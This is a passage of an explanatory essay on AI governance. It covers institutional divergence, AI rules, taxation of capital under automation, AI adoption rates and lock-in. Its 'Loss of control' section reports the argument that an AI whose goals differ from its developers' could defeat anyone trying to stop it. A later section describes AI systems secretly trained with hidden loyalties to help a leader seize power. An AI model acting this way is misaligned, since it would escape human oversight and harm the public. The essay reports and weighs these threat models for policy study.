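If one of the careful countries made its own company perfectly safe, the risk to its citizens would fall to 12.7 percent. If the careless company became as careful as the others, the risk would fall to 4.9 percent. People in the careful countries would therefore gain about ten times as much from the careless company's improvement as from perfecting their own rules.

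If one country's careless rules harmed every country equally, countries with careful rules would look no better off than the others. A researcher comparing countries might then wrongly conclude that the rules made no difference.

The second premise also depends on most societies having access to the technology. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) reports that the United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and 2.2 billion people are still offline. Engineers in both Koreas could learn the same chemistry from books, but a country that uses AI through a foreign company's servers needs that company to keep providing the service and the government that regulates it to keep allowing it. For many countries, some of the institutions that most affect the outcomes of AI will therefore be American or Chinese.

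### The size of AI rules

Most AI rules are minor compared with the institutional differences between North and South Korea. Nagar and Eaves report that the United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister, Britain set up an institute to test AI models, and the American and British testing bodies agreed to share information. None of these measures changes who owns the factories or whether voters can remove a government.

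Small rules might still have large effects. Nagar and Eaves think AI is a critical juncture, and they expect institutions to diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. That is a forecast, but a 2024 experiment provides some direct evidence that small rules can matter. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, the social network, and reported half as copyright infringement and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks.

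Under American law, platforms could face penalties for ignoring copyright complaints, but at the time no similar rule covered fake nudes. The company and the type of image were the same, so the law probably explains the difference. In 2025 Congress passed a law that requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A modest rule can clearly make a big difference to a narrow problem, but there is much less evidence that one can affect how much most people earn or how much power they have.

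### Institutions that nobody chose

Natural experiments work best when the people affected did not choose what happened to them, so the best evidence about institutions tends to come from such cases. Outside powers imposed the two Korean systems, for example, and nobody planned the deaths of European settlers. Researchers can use the surveyor's unfinished list of villages to learn what land titles do, but not whether the villagers could have persuaded the king to introduce them.

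Even powerful people can fail to get the institutions they want. Nagar and Eaves use the example of the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labor scarce. They write that eastern European lords used their power to cap workers' pay and western lords did not, but English lords also tried. In 1351, Parliament ordered wages back to their pre-plague level, but the law was hard to enforce because workers could leave for employers who would quietly pay more. English workers ended up with more freedom than Parliament had intended.

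Modern reformers often fail too. Matt Andrews, who studies government reform at Harvard, wrote in 2013 that as many as 70 percent of institutional reforms in developing countries seem to have little effect. Governments pass laws that nobody implements, or set up agencies and never staff them.

Some reforms have succeeded, such as those that followed the rise of giant industrial companies in the United States. Acemoglu thinks these reforms gave workers enough bargaining power to share in the gains from new industries such as car manufacturing. But they took decades. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law in 1890, the federal income tax followed in 1913, and workers got strong federal protection for collective bargaining only in 1935. If AI goes from helping office workers to replacing them within ten years, reform at that pace would come far too late.

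### Loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the choice of whether to build AI much more capable than people matters far more than any other. In their 2025 book, they write that if any group does this with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*). They see loss of control as the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

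They argue that an AI's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended, because developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training rather than writing its goals line by line. The difference might become obvious only once the system is powerful enough to act on it. On this argument, a system much smarter than people could then use the world's resources for its own purposes and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Developers normally learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

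Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think governance could change whether such AI arrives but could do little to change its effects. They want a treaty to halt the development of more capable AI and put advanced chips under international monitoring, with military strikes on illegal data centers as a last resort. Their book suggests that no one be allowed more than eight of the best chips from 2024 outside the monitoring system. MIRI has published a draft treaty to accompany the book.

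The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high. He puts it at perhaps 1 to 40 percent in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and elsewhere at 1 to 10 percent. He thinks many modest measures would each reduce the risk a little, and that people should push for most of them at once, including technical research and ways to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves AI. He thinks how people govern this period matters much more than when it happens.

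MacAskill also worries that calls for a ban discourage people from supporting easier measures. He describes talking to someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that impossible, and was annoyed to hear about it.

A commenter replies that the easier measures would probably not even bring the risk below 50 percent. Part of the disagreement is about speed. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do at current rates. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger acceleration, which would leave less time to notice and correct mistakes.

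A review in Lawfare lists three questions that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether AI with the wrong goals would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, would accept that building superhuman AI carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. But she objects, as quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that the book tries to prove the much harder claim that current plans cannot work at all.

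Collier's objection is persuasive, because near-certainty requires ruling out every way the developers might succeed or the AI might fail. But a government doesn't need near-certainty to support a ban, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to stop. The exact level of risk matters more for deciding whether weaker measures are worth taking. If disaster is almost certain once the AI exists, better testing and more careful companies would achieve almost nothing.

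### Who receives the income

Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would remove one of the main limits on inequality. Machines have so far needed workers to run them. When owners accumulate machines faster than the workforce grows, each extra machine is less useful, so profits per machine fall and wages rise. If AI and robots can do all the work, owners can keep adding machines without running short of workers.

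Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year, and a family with $1 million spends 2 percent of its wealth each year and reinvests the rest. After 30 years it has about $10 million. A family that used to live on wages has nothing to reinvest. An annual wealth tax of 3 percent would leave the first family with about $4.3 million, and the government could give the revenue to people without capital.

Trammell and Patel think preventing extreme inequality would require steeply progressive taxes on capital. They think countries would also have to cooperate, because owners can move capital to wherever taxes are lowest. That cooperation would be difficult. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies' profits. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

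In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what governments could tax as wages disappear. At first, governments could rely on taxing what people buy. This would stop working well if AI systems used most of the economy's resources to build more AI, because human consumption would then be a small share of economic activity. Governments would have to tax the AI systems instead. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a natural resource, since taking more now leaves less to grow.

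A government could also buy a stake in AI companies early. For $100 billion, it could buy a tenth of them while they are worth $1 trillion, but only a hundredth once they are worth $10 trillion. Taxpayers would lose money if the companies failed, but the stake would pay most if the companies succeeded, which is when people would most need the money.

Labor rules may be less reliable than taxes or ownership. Acemoglu cites research on why firms automate when workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 but could produce and earn only $45,000 in another job, and a machine can do her present work for $50,000. The firm saves $10,000 by replacing her. But the machine costs $50,000 and she then produces only $45,000 elsewhere, so the economy loses $5,000.

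A union or a minimum wage can therefore make automation more attractive unless it also gives workers a say in whether the firm replaces them. In this example, a rule against replacing the worker would make the economy $5,000 richer. If the machine's cost fell to $5,000, the same rule would cost the economy $40,000 a year, and it would be much better to let the firm automate and tax some of the gain. So tax and ownership rules could continue to influence income for longer than rules that protect particular jobs, provided voters still have enough power to keep them.

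### How quickly people use AI

The table gives Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI in April to June 2026. Most of the figures come from Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The figure for Thailand comes from a September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9.

| | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
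| UAE | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Germany | 32.3% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The United States leads in inventing AI but ranked only 21st in using it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) says that the leading countries invested early in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. The ranking does not simply follow how inclusive a country's institutions are. The UAE, a monarchy without political parties, has more than twice the American rate of AI use.

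South Korea offers some evidence that policy can raise AI adoption. In the second half of 2025, its adoption rate was 30.7 percent, close to Germany's 28.6 percent. By the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's rate had risen 9.9 percentage points and Germany's 3.7. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* reports that Microsoft credited South Korea's 2025 increase partly to a new AI law, a national strategy committee and $1.2 billion for AI education. But Microsoft also credited better AI performance in Korean and a craze for making cartoon-style images, which were not government policies.

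These estimates are rough. They rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, according to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. They only partly cover Apple devices and lack consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. They also count a student who asks one question the same as an engineer who uses AI all day.

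The rate is 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap is growing. Al Bayan reports that Microsoft attributes the gap to poor access to electricity and the internet, and a lack of digital skills. A government can improve all three without a treaty, and its own people get most of the benefit. These policies are therefore a fairly dependable way to change outcomes, though the advantage may shrink as other countries catch up. They do little to change the risks from the most advanced systems, which people without electricity also face.

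### Power that might last

Dictators grow old, and their successors often want different things. Soldiers change sides, officials steal, and foreign armies invade. These ordinary events have so far limited how long any group can impose its wishes on a society.

Advanced AI might lead to lock-in. By one definition collected in *What is lock-in?*, this occurs when some feature of the world becomes very likely to stay the same for a very long time. Early arguments for the idea were fairly thin. Holden Karnofsky, who considered it important, called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman then made a much more detailed case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022).

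Some researchers argue that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and keep pursuing them. Suppose a ruler stores seven copies of their instructions, each with a 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, and every year restores all seven to the version that most of them share. The instructions would change only if at least four copies failed in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3 million. But a shared design flaw could corrupt all seven copies at once, so using independent designs would reduce that risk.

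AI systems could also replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel, and a government that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically feasible if people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. The institution would also need enough power to overcome all rivals, and several nuclear-armed countries would try hard to stop it from gaining that power.

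Later work examines how this might begin. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state or company executive could use AI to seize power with very few human supporters. That leader might have sole access to the best systems, or secretly train widely used systems to be loyal to him. The paper recommends checking models for hidden loyalties and ensuring no single person controls the most powerful ones. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that some choices could have lasting effects even without one world government, for instance if AI systems keep goals that today's developers gave them.

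These measures against coups are no more drastic than many existing rules for banks and armies. If they prevented even one permanent dictatorship, their effects would outlast those of any tax. But some ways of reducing the risk of losing control of AI could make lock-in more likely. MacAskill warns that intense centralization of AI development could make it easier for a group to seize power. A treaty that put all advanced chips under one authority would also have to limit that authority's power.

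### Comparing a modest rule with a drastic one

Leverage, as used so far, assumes that someone can make the choice. But some choices are much harder to make than others, so comparing them requires another factor:

leverage = chance of carrying the choice out × difference it makes × how long the difference lasts

Suppose the risk of permanently losing control of AI is 1 percent a year. One group campaigns for a rule requiring outside experts to test each new model before its developer uses it for research. Another campaigns for a worldwide ban on building more capable models. The numbers in the table are invented.

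| | Chance of success | Cut in yearly risk | Duration | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 50% | 0.2 points | 10 years | 1.0 point |
| Worldwide ban | 3% | 0.9 points | 20 years | 0.54 points |

The testing rule does less than a quarter as much good each year as the ban and lasts half as long, but it has almost twice the leverage because it is much more likely to happen. The ban would have more leverage if its chance of success were above about 5.6 percent, and few people can reliably tell a 3 percent chance from a 6 percent one.

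If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, testing would barely reduce the risk, so the ban would be the better choice even if it had only a very small chance of success. If MacAskill is right, the better choice depends on how much each policy would reduce the risk and how likely each is to succeed. Two people who agree about politics can therefore support different policies because they disagree about the technology.

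The two campaigns could also affect each other. If winning the testing rule raised the chance of a ban from 3 to 5 percent, perhaps because inspectors gained experience, that would add 0.18 points to the rule's leverage. If the rule made voters complacent and halved the chance of a ban, that would subtract 0.135 points. The calculation also leaves out the harm the policies could do, which matters a great deal. A 20-year ban could delay medical treatments that would have saved many lives, while a few weeks of testing would delay them much less.

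Duration can dominate the result. A measure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of shaping society for a million years has an expected effect of 1,000 years, compared with 5 years for the testing rule. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 instead, the expected effect is 10 years. Nobody can estimate such small chances that precisely, so the calculation is much more useful for comparing rules that last a decade or two than for ranking ways to prevent a permanent dictatorship.
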